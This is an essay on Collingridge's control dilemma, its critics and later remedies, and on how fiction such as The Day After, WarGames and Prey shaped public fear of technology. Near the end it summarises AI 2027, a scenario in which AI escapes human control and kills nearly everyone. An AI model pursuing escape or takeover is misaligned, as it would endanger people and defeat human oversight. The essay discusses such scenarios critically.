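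Investment and organised interests make an established technology harder to control. Owners can't recover the money they have spent on machines that do only one job, so they fight any rule that would make those machines useless, and their employees often join them. Parson observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to particular people or firms, while its harms are delayed and spread across everyone. By the time anyone proposes a control, the people who would lose from it know who they are, but many of the people it would protect have not yet fallen ill.

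Collingridge found obstacles besides entrenchment. Rival firms or countries can become so sure of the future that they compete only to reach it first and stop looking at alternatives. Experts can become dogmatic, especially when the organisations that pay them are committed to a technology. Genus and Stirling mention the "Kehoe" problem, in which a few experts dominate a field of research. It is named after Robert Kehoe, whose mistaken idea of a safe level of lead went almost unchallenged for decades.

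Collingridge also considered scale, looking for long construction times, large units, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure. Engineers like big plants because each unit of output costs less. But if a big plant proves to be a mistake, its owners find out late and have to write off a lot of money.

### Why he rejected better forecasting

Collingridge thought better prediction could not solve the knowledge problem, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes of a new technology. Bayesian decision theory depends on such a list. An official gives each outcome a probability, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in and picks the option with the best average result. An official in 1908 would not have thought to list smog, so he would not have given it a probability at all. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance, as opposed to deciding under risk, where people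 know the possible outcomes and roughly how likely each one is.

Collingridge took his alternative from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory true but can make progress by finding where it is false. He applied this to policy. Officials can't prove in advance that a decision is right, but they can arrange to learn quickly if it is wrong. He also thought the demand for proof was harmful, because people who must justify a choice beforehand have a reason to play down their doubts.

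Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners fear blackouts more than waste, so they forecast generous growth in electricity demand and build large power stations to meet it. With plenty of electricity, customers buy electric heaters. Demand rises, the forecast looks accurate, and the planners make another like it. Insulating houses might have been cheaper, but nobody finds out, because the planners considered only the harm from a shortage.

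### Corrigible choices

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are corrigible, or easy to correct. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, if the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and if they can undo it quickly and cheaply. He thought preferring such decisions was the same as choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open.

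Collingridge defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves wrong. When nobody can estimate that cost, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since there is less to lose. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones. A utility that orders one huge power station may have to guess demand ten years ahead. If it adds small stations that each take two years to build, it needs to guess only two years ahead and can stop ordering when demand stalls. It will probably pay more for each unit of electricity, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive.

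Collingridge wanted people to keep checking old technologies as well as new ones, for as long as anyone could still argue about them. He expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, provided others could challenge them. He drew much of this from the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that governments do better by "muddling through" in small steps than by following a grand plan. Collingridge went further and said that societies should avoid any decision they can't take in small steps, which, taken literally, would rule out most large dams.

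### An example in invented units

In an invented example, a new technology has probability p of causing harm worth 100 units. The government can prevent all of the harm by imposing a control now for 5 units, or it can wait until it knows whether the technology is harmful. If the technology proves harmless, waiting costs nothing. If it proves harmful, 40 of the 100 units of harm have already happened, and a late control costs 30 because the technology is entrenched. Waiting therefore costs 70p on average, so early control is cheaper when p is above 5/70, or about 7 per cent.

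This calculation includes the power problem but leaves out the knowledge problem, because it assumes that the government knows exactly what to control. Suppose instead that the early control is poorly aimed and stops only half the harm, and that the government adds no further control later. Early control then costs 5 + 50p on average, which is less than 70p only when p is above 25 per cent. The probability of harm must therefore be more than three times as high as before for early control to be worth it.

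Under Collingridge's remedy, the government instead spends 1 unit on making the technology easier to change, perhaps by requiring small plants and regular measurements. If the harm is real, people notice it sooner, after only 20 units of harm, and late control costs 8. The average cost is 1 + 28p. This is cheaper than waiting when p is above 1/42, or about 2.4 per cent, and cheaper than perfectly aimed early control when p is below 4/28, or about 14.3 per cent. It is cheaper than the poorly aimed control at every probability.

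| Probability of harm | Wait | Early control, well aimed | Early control, poorly aimed | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 5 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 7 | 5 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 14 | 5 | 15 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 35 | 5 | 30 | 15 |

Collingridge would have objected to using p, since he denied that anyone could know it. But an official who can't give a figure may still be able to say whether the chance is nearer to 1 per cent or to 50, and here that would be enough to choose. The result depends heavily on the cost of flexibility. If flexibility cost more than 3 units, then at every probability either waiting or well-aimed early control would cost less.

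### Can anyone price flexibility?

Croy's main objection was about that price. Collingridge said that nobody in 1908 could have foreseen air pollution from cars. Croy replied that, in that case, nobody then could have known that the air needed monitoring or worked out what monitoring would cost. A developer can't spend the whole budget on detecting and correcting errors, so someone has to decide how much flexibility to buy. That decision requires some prediction of how bad the errors will be, so Collingridge's remedy depended on the prediction he had rejected.

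Croy also thought that "keep your options open" was poor advice as it stood. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and countless options always remain. The important thing is to keep the useful ones open, which again takes foresight. Speed is also sometimes more important than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

Collingridge partly answered this by arguing that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This seems right. When a utility orders a power station, it knows how long construction will take and how much of the money it could recover. These facts are enough to rank two designs by flexibility, but not to decide how much extra to pay for the more flexible one, so Croy's objection still holds on that point. He settled for a more modest rule, that developers should always include some corrigible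 designs among the alternatives they pursue.

Some harms occur before anyone can correct the technology. de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, gives the example of large quantum computers, which might break the codes that now protect private data. The danger comes from what the machine is for, so an adaptable design would not remove it. Harms that take years to appear cause a different difficulty, because Collingridge's definition requires people to discover a mistake quickly. Mesothelioma, for example, appears about 40 years after exposure to asbestos. A factory that could have switched to another material in a week would still have made its workers ill for decades before anyone saw a reason to switch.

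### Is it really a dilemma?

A true dilemma has only two possibilities, both bad. Croy denied that every technology is either too new for people to know its effects or too established for them to control it. Most are in between, and people can predict their effects to some degree. The electric car was new in a sense in 1990, but after eighty years of petrol cars, anyone could forecast its effects far better than those of the car in 1908. Sollie also concluded that the control dilemma "is not a dilemma after all".

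Croy is right about the logic. Knowledge grows gradually and change gradually becomes harder, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and can still do so easily. The dilemma is then a factual claim that this period is usually short or missing. There was such a period for leaded petrol. A chemist warned the government before the first sale, but officials let the opportunity pass.

Collingridge's claim is hard to test. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that he was vague about what "early" and "late" mean. If "early" means only "before people know enough", the claim that people know too little early on is true by definition, and no case could count against it.

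Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about knowledge is that only facts about consequences count. But a good deal of modern research has a stated purpose from the start, and people can ask whether they want that purpose before they know the consequences. For example, they can object to a project because it aims to make a virus more infectious. The assumption about power is that a government controls a technology from outside, as an engineer adjusts a machine. Researchers and the bodies that fund them can also shape a project from within, while it is still easy to change. That works best when they share the public's worries, as many biologists did in 1974. It can go badly when they don't, as it did in the lead industry.

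The two halves of the dilemma also affect each other. Collingridge's timetable suggests that knowledge arrives automatically as a technology spreads. Parson discusses it alongside a 1993 argument about fisheries by Donald Ludwig and two colleagues. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and the people who profit from fishing press officials to settle the doubt in favour of a larger catch. In such a case the power problem makes the knowledge problem worse, and waiting may not bring better evidence.

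### Six kinds of risk

Parson, a professor of environmental law in Los Angeles, tested the dilemma against about forty years of regulation. He argued that rich democracies have often controlled technological risks, although the dilemma, taken to its extreme, implies that societies never can. He then asked what distinguished the cases. He separated the state of knowledge from the means of control, and found three types of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have managed badly.

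| Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Exhaust gases, industrial waste | Good | Ordinary regulation, after a political fight | Better |
| Precaution built into the system | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Limited | Strong, with few and skilled operators | Better |
| Risk from research itself | Gene splicing, altered flu viruses, particle colliders | Very weak | Very strong, through public funding | Better |
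| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Smog, CFCs, acid rain | Disputed at first | Weak, because use is already widespread | Worse |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, climate engineering, genetic enhancement | Weak | Weak, because users are scattered | Worse |
| Loosely defined technology | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, artificial intelligence | Weak | Weak, because rules easily miss their target | Worse |

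The first row contradicts Collingridge most directly. A new kind of factory still burns fuel and produces waste, and chemists know what those do, whereas Collingridge assumed that a new technology's harms must be obscure. Regulators began controlling car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they largely caught up. Parson admits that this counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay and the damage doesn't suddenly become irreversible.

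Parson's verdict on nuclear power is more surprising, since Collingridge thought it the clearest case of the dilemma. Parson cites an estimate that the 1986 Chernobyl accident will eventually kill about 4,000 people from cancer, in addition to about 35 who died soon afterwards. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. Parson suggests that the United States could replace its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors, suffer three such disasters a year and still save thousands of lives. On his own 2010 figure, it would save about 1,100, and none if an earlier United Nations estimate of 10,000 deaths were right. His claim that coal has been far deadlier is still well supported. But Collingridge objected to more than accidents. A reactor can run safely for forty years and still be a very expensive mistake, and Parson counts nuclear waste and the spread of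 weapons material as unsolved problems.

Parson also discusses the risks of research itself. When physicists planned new colliders, a few experts feared that the collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, while others called this impossible. The colliders ran and nothing happened, but Parson acknowledges that the risk assessments may have been little more than a ritual and that humanity may simply have been lucky.

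Parson concludes that, among the harder types, a newly discovered way of causing harm is a better predictor of delay than a new technology. CFCs were already familiar when Molina and Rowland worked out what they did to ozone. When a harm is newly discovered, scientists have honest doubts about the mechanism, and companies that already sell the product have a reason to prolong those doubts. Much of the harm from smartphones depends on what people choose to do, such as reading messages while driving, and millions of users are harder for governments to police than a few chemical plants. A broad name such as "nanotechnology" covers so many activities that a rule covering everything with that name will restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work.

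The six types are Parson's own grouping, and he doesn't claim that they are complete or sharply separate. He chose cases to illustrate them rather than counting all technologies, so the table can't show how common success has been. The table is most useful for identifying which half of the dilemma applies in a given case. For example, nuclear engineers had limited knowledge but strong control, and careful design made up for much of what they didn't know.

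For the harder types, Parson would impose more controls early, including limits on some research, and adjust them as knowledge improves. He would also give technical agencies more authority to decide what the rules cover, which he concedes would move power away from elected bodies. Collingridge, who blamed experts for much of the trouble, would probably have disliked that change.

### The pacing problem

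People often confuse the dilemma with the pacing problem, which is that law changes more slowly than technology. In 2009, the American writer Larry Downes described it as a law of modern life: technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Inventors combine existing tools in new ways and people adopt the results quickly, but legislatures act slowly. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but would not solve the knowledge problem. Even if a parliament in 1908 could have passed any law overnight, it would not have known which law about cars to pass.

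Opponents of early regulation see the dilemma as an excuse for restricting new technologies before they have hurt anyone. They argue that calls to act "upstream" rarely come with a workable plan, that a ban based on a hypothetical harm deprives people of real benefits, and that societies usually adapt to new technologies over time. Their point about lost benefits is strong. In the invented example, early control wastes 5 units whenever the technology turns out to be harmless, and poorly aimed control is worse than waiting if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent.

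The argument works less well against Collingridge himself, who recommended small, reversible decisions rather than pre-emptive bans. He borrowed this idea from Charles Lindblom, who wrote about "muddling through". Unlike these critics, he thought a society can adapt only if somebody has kept the technology adaptable. Relying on people to adjust afterwards also doesn't protect them from harms that stay hidden for decades, as asbestos cancers did.

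### What later users left out

Collingridge's admirers have also been selective. Since about 2010 his dilemma has been a standard reference in "responsible innovation", a movement in universities and research funding that tries to bring public concerns into research early. Genus and Stirling found that writers in the movement quote the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. They take up corrigibility, but tend to pass over the hedging circle, competition, scale and the dogmatism of experts, the parts that explain why powerful organisations stay with a bad choice. Without those parts, the dilemma looks like a problem of timing that better consultation might solve.

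Genus and Stirling find gaps in Collingridge's argument as well. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but never explained how to identify them or how they could prevail against a large company. Genus and Stirling also doubt that small steps are enough for problems like climate change, which call for rapid change on a huge scale. Burning coal is an entrenched technology, and replacing it in time may take the kind of large commitment Collingridge warned against.

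Despite these criticisms, the dilemma still describes a common tendency, though not a law. The claim about entrenchment is its strongest part, because even Parson's well-managed cases involved fights with people who already depended on the technology. The knowledge problem is weaker than Collingridge supposed, because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. His advice is good when flexibility is easy to preserve and mistakes show up quickly. It fails for harms that are sudden and irreversible, and for those that take a generation to appear.

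### Later ways round the dilemma

Some recent proposals return to the knowledge problem that Collingridge gave up on. De Jong suggests matching ethical questions to a technology's maturity, starting from NASA's nine-level scale, which runs from basic research at level 1 to a product in use at level 9. At levels 1 to 3, ethicists would examine what is promised about a technology, who makes the promises, and who would live with the results. At levels 4 to 6, when prototypes exist, they could begin to assess likely consequences, and from level 7 they could study actual effects in detail. De Jong puts quantum computers on the lowest levels and quantum sensors on the middle or upper ones, so the two call for different questions even though people discuss them together.

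This could stop committees from spending years on products that may never exist. It doesn't address the power problem, because the most detailed questions still come last, when a product is nearly on sale. De Jong also accepts that a very large but unlikely danger may deserve early attention, so officials who worry about broken codes don't have to wait for a prototype.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes running experiments on technologies that do not exist yet. Researchers describe or simulate a future product, vary its features and record how people behave. From 2016, the three researchers and their colleagues asked people what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid hitting someone. People generally wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers. One of these studies, the Moral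 Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. In other experiments, a human secretly controlled a robot "boss" so that researchers could see whether people would obey it.

Regulators can use results like these to spot a conflict before any company has built a factory that depends on one answer. For example, if buyers refuse cars that might sacrifice them, a rule requiring such cars could slow the adoption of a safer technology. The three researchers say their work informed policy recommendations and later legislation on driverless cars, though they admit such influence is hard to trace.

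Rahwan and colleagues list three ways such an experiment can mislead. People may not behave as they imagine they would, the real product may differ from the simulated one, and society may have changed by the time it arrives. About twenty years ago, surveys asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology never developed in that direction. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying products that exist at least as a small prototype and whose effects are moderate and appear quickly. For artificial intelligence, they suggest testing narrow uses such as medical triage instead of trying to simulate the transformation of a whole society.

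That advice is sensible, but it limits how far the method can overcome the dilemma. An hour-long experiment might have shown that social media makes people envious, but it could not have shown what happens to a town whose buses stop running because everyone has bought a car.

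## From 1983: what fiction does to public fear of technology

Novelists and film-makers also show people technologies that do not exist yet, and reach far more people than any laboratory experiment. Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs before he worked out how a chain reaction might start. Since then, people have credited fiction with changing public beliefs about technologies and how leaders respond to them. Others complain that it makes real warnings easier to dismiss.

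Surveys and experiments can test claims about how fiction affects the public. Testing whether a film influenced a president requires evidence of what he knew and planned before he saw it. The claim that fiction leads people to dismiss warnings is the hardest to test, because someone who dismisses a warning as science fiction might have rejected it anyway.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, according to Overpeck's *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (2012). The film follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman through the attack and the weeks after it, and most of them are dead or dying by the end. In one scene farmers scoff at government advice to scrape off the radioactive topsoil and plant again.

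The film contradicted recent claims by officials. T. K. Jones, a deputy under-secretary of defence, had claimed that people could survive in ditches covered with doors and dirt if there were "enough shovels to go around". The film's writer had drawn on a 1979 report in which a congressional research office openly doubted that plans to help survivors would be effective. An official could therefore have checked the basis for the invented story.

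Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons got advance copies of the film and organised viewing parties, hoping to recruit millions. Conservatives predicted public hysteria. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group, cleared their schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers, but few people called the hotlines.

The advance publicity gave researchers time to prepare. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random nationwide telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. The film did not transform views on nuclear war and armaments. The one surprising change was a gain for President Reagan, whose policies the director had meant to attack.

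Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the many other studies of the film. Researchers had questioned national, local and classroom samples, from minutes to months after the broadcast, and repeatedly found no effect on the nuclear policies people preferred. A 1970 study had found that *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the real bombings, made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war but likewise did not change their views on policy.

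*The Day After* made viewers expect less food, worse medical care and fewer survivors after a nuclear war than they had expected before watching. They also thought about nuclear war more often, though this faded after several weeks, and people who had not watched the film reported thinking about it more too.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) argued in *Fallout From The Day After* that opinion polls had missed much of the film's effect because they concentrated on government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found that people's feelings about nuclear war and estimates of its probability had changed. Respondents felt less able to help prevent a war, yet more of them intended to try. Fiske, by contrast, had concluded that the film had essentially no impact on how likely people thought war was or on their sense of their own political power.

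The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but the timing of the surveys may explain part of the difference. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes across their whole sample, including people who had not seen the film, and attributed them to the publicity around it. Other news could have had the same effect. Two days after the broadcast, the West German parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles, and the next day the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks. Surveys taken on a single evening avoid most of this problem, but they can't detect an effect that takes a week to develop.

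### Why so many viewers moved so little

Most Americans already agreed with the film. According to Fiske, 77 per cent supported a freeze by both superpowers, and about 70 per cent rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, notes that the sense of imminent war had peaked in 1982, a year before the broadcast. Reagan said that people had learned nothing new from the film.

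The film also left open what to do about the danger. Right after it ended, Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy had been based on this for decades. Freeze campaigners drew the opposite lesson from the film. A television news programme followed two families with opposing views. One called the film propaganda, the other called it a slap in the face for the complacent, and each came away more convinced of its existing view.

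Political views also tend to come from upbringing, social groups and lifelong values, which two hours of television can do little to change. Even frightened viewers may have seen nothing useful to do. Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists differed from other Americans less in their opinions than in how often they thought about nuclear war and how strongly they believed that citizens could prevent it. *The Day After* made people think about the danger but gave them no reason to feel they could reduce it. One group had planned to advertise a free telephone number during the film, but ABC refused to run the advertisement then or for the next 48 hours.

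Some kinds of fear can make people more politically active, and others less. Powell describes a 1986 analysis of surveys of American high-school seniors that separated concern about nuclear war from despair. The concerned students worried often and tended to take an interest in politics. Those in despair thought humanity would probably be annihilated, and they tended to avoid politics. The two attitudes were uncorrelated, so a film that increases fear could produce either response.

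### Films about robots and AI

Two theories explain how fiction might change beliefs. According to cultivation theory, which the communication scholar George Gerbner developed from the late 1960s, long exposure to the same kinds of portrayal slowly shapes what people think the world is like. Someone who watches crime dramas every night, for example, may come to overestimate how common murder is. If this is right, researchers should compare heavy viewers with light ones rather than rely on studies of a single film.

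Transportation means absorption in a story. A viewer absorbed in following the characters has less attention left for arguing with the message, so even one film might change a belief. To test this, researchers need to know how absorbed each viewer was.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his friendly robot carer, or another science-fiction comedy that had no robots. The students who saw the robot film said they had a much clearer idea than the other group of what such robots could do for old people. The gap was about one point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large about two weeks later.

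The film did not make the students significantly more willing to use a robot, either immediately or after the delay. Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that it had an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that robots fitted their own principles, and students who felt this way were more willing to use one. But the experiment randomized only which film each student saw, so the later links are correlations, and students who already liked gadgets might have scored high on all three measures. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest overall effect. Both films absorbed their audiences equally, so absorption did not explain the results.

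Frightening robots have had surprisingly little effect on public opinion. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe a survey of 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of scaring people with science fiction. Carpenter and Young found that the label did not make people more hostile to the weapons. Carpenter had also found that support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether or not the campaign's name included "killer robots".

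Carpenter and Young also asked people which science-fiction films they had seen. Half the sample got this question before the questions about the weapons, and half got it afterwards. Being reminded of the films first made no significant difference overall. But people who had seen a great many were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. People had chosen for themselves how much science fiction to watch, so the films may not have caused their views. Someone who already distrusts military machines may enjoy films about them going wrong.

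Few people seem to think of films first when they think about AI. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults what came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Nearly half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers", 13 per cent mentioned dangers, and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, under 2 per cent, named *The Terminator* or Skynet, the military computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the films.

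Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. Asking the same people twice shows whether heavy viewers changed their minds more than light viewers did, which asking once cannot. How much science fiction people watched did not by itself predict any change in their support for AI, but how often they followed technology news did. People who followed it nearly every day became more favourable than those who seldom did, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. At the time, news coverage presented AI as a source of progress more often than as a threat.

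Watching science fiction mattered slightly in combination with other habits. People who watched a lot of it and also followed technology news became more favourable to AI, while those who watched a lot and often talked about technology became less favourable. The combinations the researchers tested explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's later views, so they are weak grounds for blaming or crediting Hollywood for those views.

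In some studies, science-fiction viewers are more enthusiastic about strange technologies than other people are. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about uploading minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to support both ideas, although neither is possible and television dramas have shown uploaded minds being tortured and enslaved. Immersion seemed to explain the link for habitable planets, since viewers who felt absorbed in science fiction were more supportive. However, the survey took place only once, and people who already like the idea of living on Mars may watch more science fiction because of it.

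Karim Nader and colleagues at the University of Texas used focus groups and an online survey to study what Americans know about AI. People who thought that films and television portrayed AI realistically were more likely to imagine it as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a threat to jobs or a means of surveillance. This is again only a correlation, but it suggests that fiction may have more influence on which dangers people picture than on how worried they are.

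### What presidents watched

A film that leaves the public unmoved could still matter if it affects one powerful viewer. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the weekend it opened. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, Reagan described the plot a few days later to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like it could really happen.

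Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The president's question led to an inquiry that fed into the directive, which is good evidence that the film had an effect. It is not proof, since Reagan might have signed something similar a few years later without the film.

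Specialists already knew about the danger. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that computers with many users on remote terminals could not keep secret information secure, and he led a Pentagon study that reached similar conclusions in 1970. When the screenwriters of *WarGames* wanted to know whether their plot was plausible, they asked Ware. Officials had therefore had a credible warning for 16 years before Reagan saw the film. *WarGames* brought that warning to someone with the power to act on it, in a form he was willing to watch.

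Even after the problem had the president's attention, the government disagreed about the remedy. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which runs electronic spying, influence over civilian computers as well as military ones. Congress objected, and in 1987 it passed a law that gave another agency the job of setting standards for civilian computers.

Reagan saw *The Day After* on 10 October 1983, some weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that day that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed", and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. Overpeck reports from Reagan's memoirs that the film showed Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war, and that he later ordered faster work on missile defence. But he still placed new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

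Some admirers of the film connect it, on weak grounds, with the 1987 treaty in which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap those missiles. Reagan had already said on the radio in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he had announced his missile defence plan in March 1983. That November, the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a real attack, which alarmed Reagan when he learned of it. Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The film may have strengthened a conviction Reagan already held, but the treaty had many other causes.

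The evidence about Joe Biden is weaker still. In 2023 he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that October he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed was saying that the film added to Biden's concern, and he did not say it led to the order. In July, the month the film opened, the White House had obtained safety promises from seven AI companies and was already preparing the order.

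Leaders may also respond to a film because they expect it to move voters. The Reagan administration put its secretary of state on television minutes after *The Day After* ended, although the surveys soon showed that few viewers had changed their minds. *AI-powered narrative building for facilitating public participation and engagement* quotes a project by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which concluded that policymakers may respond to misleading stories about AI because the stories resonate with the public or because policymakers themselves believe them. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from consultations rather than measured effects.

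### Grey goo

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that badly designed ones might multiply out of control and consume all living things, a prospect that became known as "grey goo". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert, brought a similar fear to a much larger audience. In 2003 the British press reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the subject.

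Their July 2004 report found no evidence that self-copying machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. The two academies were more concerned about substances that factories were already making. Particles can become more reactive when they are very small, and some carbon nanotubes are long and thin like asbestos fibres. The academies advised laboratories and factories to treat such materials as hazardous, and regulators to treat them as new chemicals even if the same substance was already sold in larger pieces.

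*Prey* had not turned the British public against nanotechnology. In a survey of about 1,000 people for the inquiry, 29 per cent had heard of it and 19 per cent could give any definition. Of those who could, 68 per cent expected it to improve life and 4 per cent expected it to make life worse.

Many scientists feared that talk of grey goo would discredit the whole field, and by 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term. But the association does not seem to have hurt the nanoparticle warning much. In 2008 researchers reported that long nanotubes injected into mice caused damage like that from asbestos. In 2009, five years after the 2004 report, the European Union adopted a law requiring cosmetics makers to label ingredients in nanoparticle form. This first control covered only one kind of product, and labels do not prevent exposure.

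The scare may even have helped. Without the headlines about grey goo, the government might not have commissioned a study in 2003, and the more ordinary danger might have received attention later. The academies examined the fictional risk and explained why they thought it remote, which left them free to concentrate on the real one.

### The *Terminator* problem

Editors often illustrate articles about AI with the metal skull and red eyes of the robot in *The Terminator* (1984). Many AI researchers dislike this. In *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, nine of the ten researchers interviewed in Britain and four of the eight in Canada said that public portrayals exaggerated or oversimplified what AI could do. One complained that journalists reported it as though it came "from the films". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*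 worried that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract people from present problems. One said that superintelligence isn't necessarily the greatest risk just because stories about it are easy to tell.

These experts know AI well, but they were guessing at how such images affect other people. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tested this. Participants saw either menacing pictures, including Skynet, or friendly helper robots, together with text that presented AI as a danger or as progress. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw the menacing pictures with the text about danger. The pictures seem to have reinforced the warning rather than weakened it by making it look silly.

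The experiment, however, measured support for AI, not whether people found the warning credible. It also provides little evidence about officials and scientists, whose scepticism matters more when someone proposes a control. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons still accuse campaigners of scaremongering, although Carpenter and Young found that the "killer robots" label did not increase public fear. The accusation can influence a policy debate even if the label does not make the public more afraid.

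Showing that Skynet is absurd also does not answer the more serious warnings about AI. In *The Terminator*, Skynet decides to exterminate people and builds an army of robots to do it, whereas many researchers worry about a capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal and does harm without hatred or a robot body. One response to *The Day After* similarly failed to address the film's warning. When a reporter asked a supporter of the nuclear deterrent whether the film's picture of life after a war was accurate, she replied that it might or might not be, but that people should consider who had made it. She was judging the film-makers, although the congressional report behind the film could have answered the question.

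### Warnings written as stories

Some people who want to warn the public now write the stories themselves. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It describes, mostly month by month, how a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research until it has systems far more capable than people. It has two endings. In one, the company and its Chinese rival keep racing, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though only a small group of them.

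Unlike *Prey*, *AI 2027* presents its reasoning and forecasts alongside the story. Readers can check parts of these, such as the estimates of computing power, and dispute the rest. Vice President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. That shows only that he was aware of the argument, much as Reagan's diary shows only that he watched a film.

A story can show readers what a list of risks leaves out, such as who would have to make each decision, in which month and under what pressure, and why a sensible manager might keep going. Writing the story also exposes gaps in the argument, because a writer who claims that an AI could escape human control has to explain how it would do so while its makers were watching.

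Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because it is easier to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second scenario is just one way the first could happen, but its average estimate was about three times as high, at 0.47 per cent compared with 0.14 per cent.

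*AI 2027* can therefore seem too convincing to some readers and too much like a thriller to others. The year in the title is another problem. Its authors considered 2027 a likely year for the main events, but Kokotajlo's own middle estimate at publication was 2028, and some of his colleagues expected them later. He moved his estimate further back during 2025. Revising a forecast as evidence comes in is good practice, but to readers who remember only the title, it looks like a failed prediction.

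The astronomer Carl Sagan had faced a similar choice in 1983. He and his colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block the sun and freeze crops, an effect they called nuclear winter. According to Powell, Sagan hired a public relations firm to help. By his account, Sagan then described the theory in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, three weeks before *The Day After* aired and nearly two months before the scientific paper appeared. Artists painted the Earth disappearing under dark clouds. Sagan wrote that temperatures could fall to −25°C, and the magazine invited readers to send letters to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

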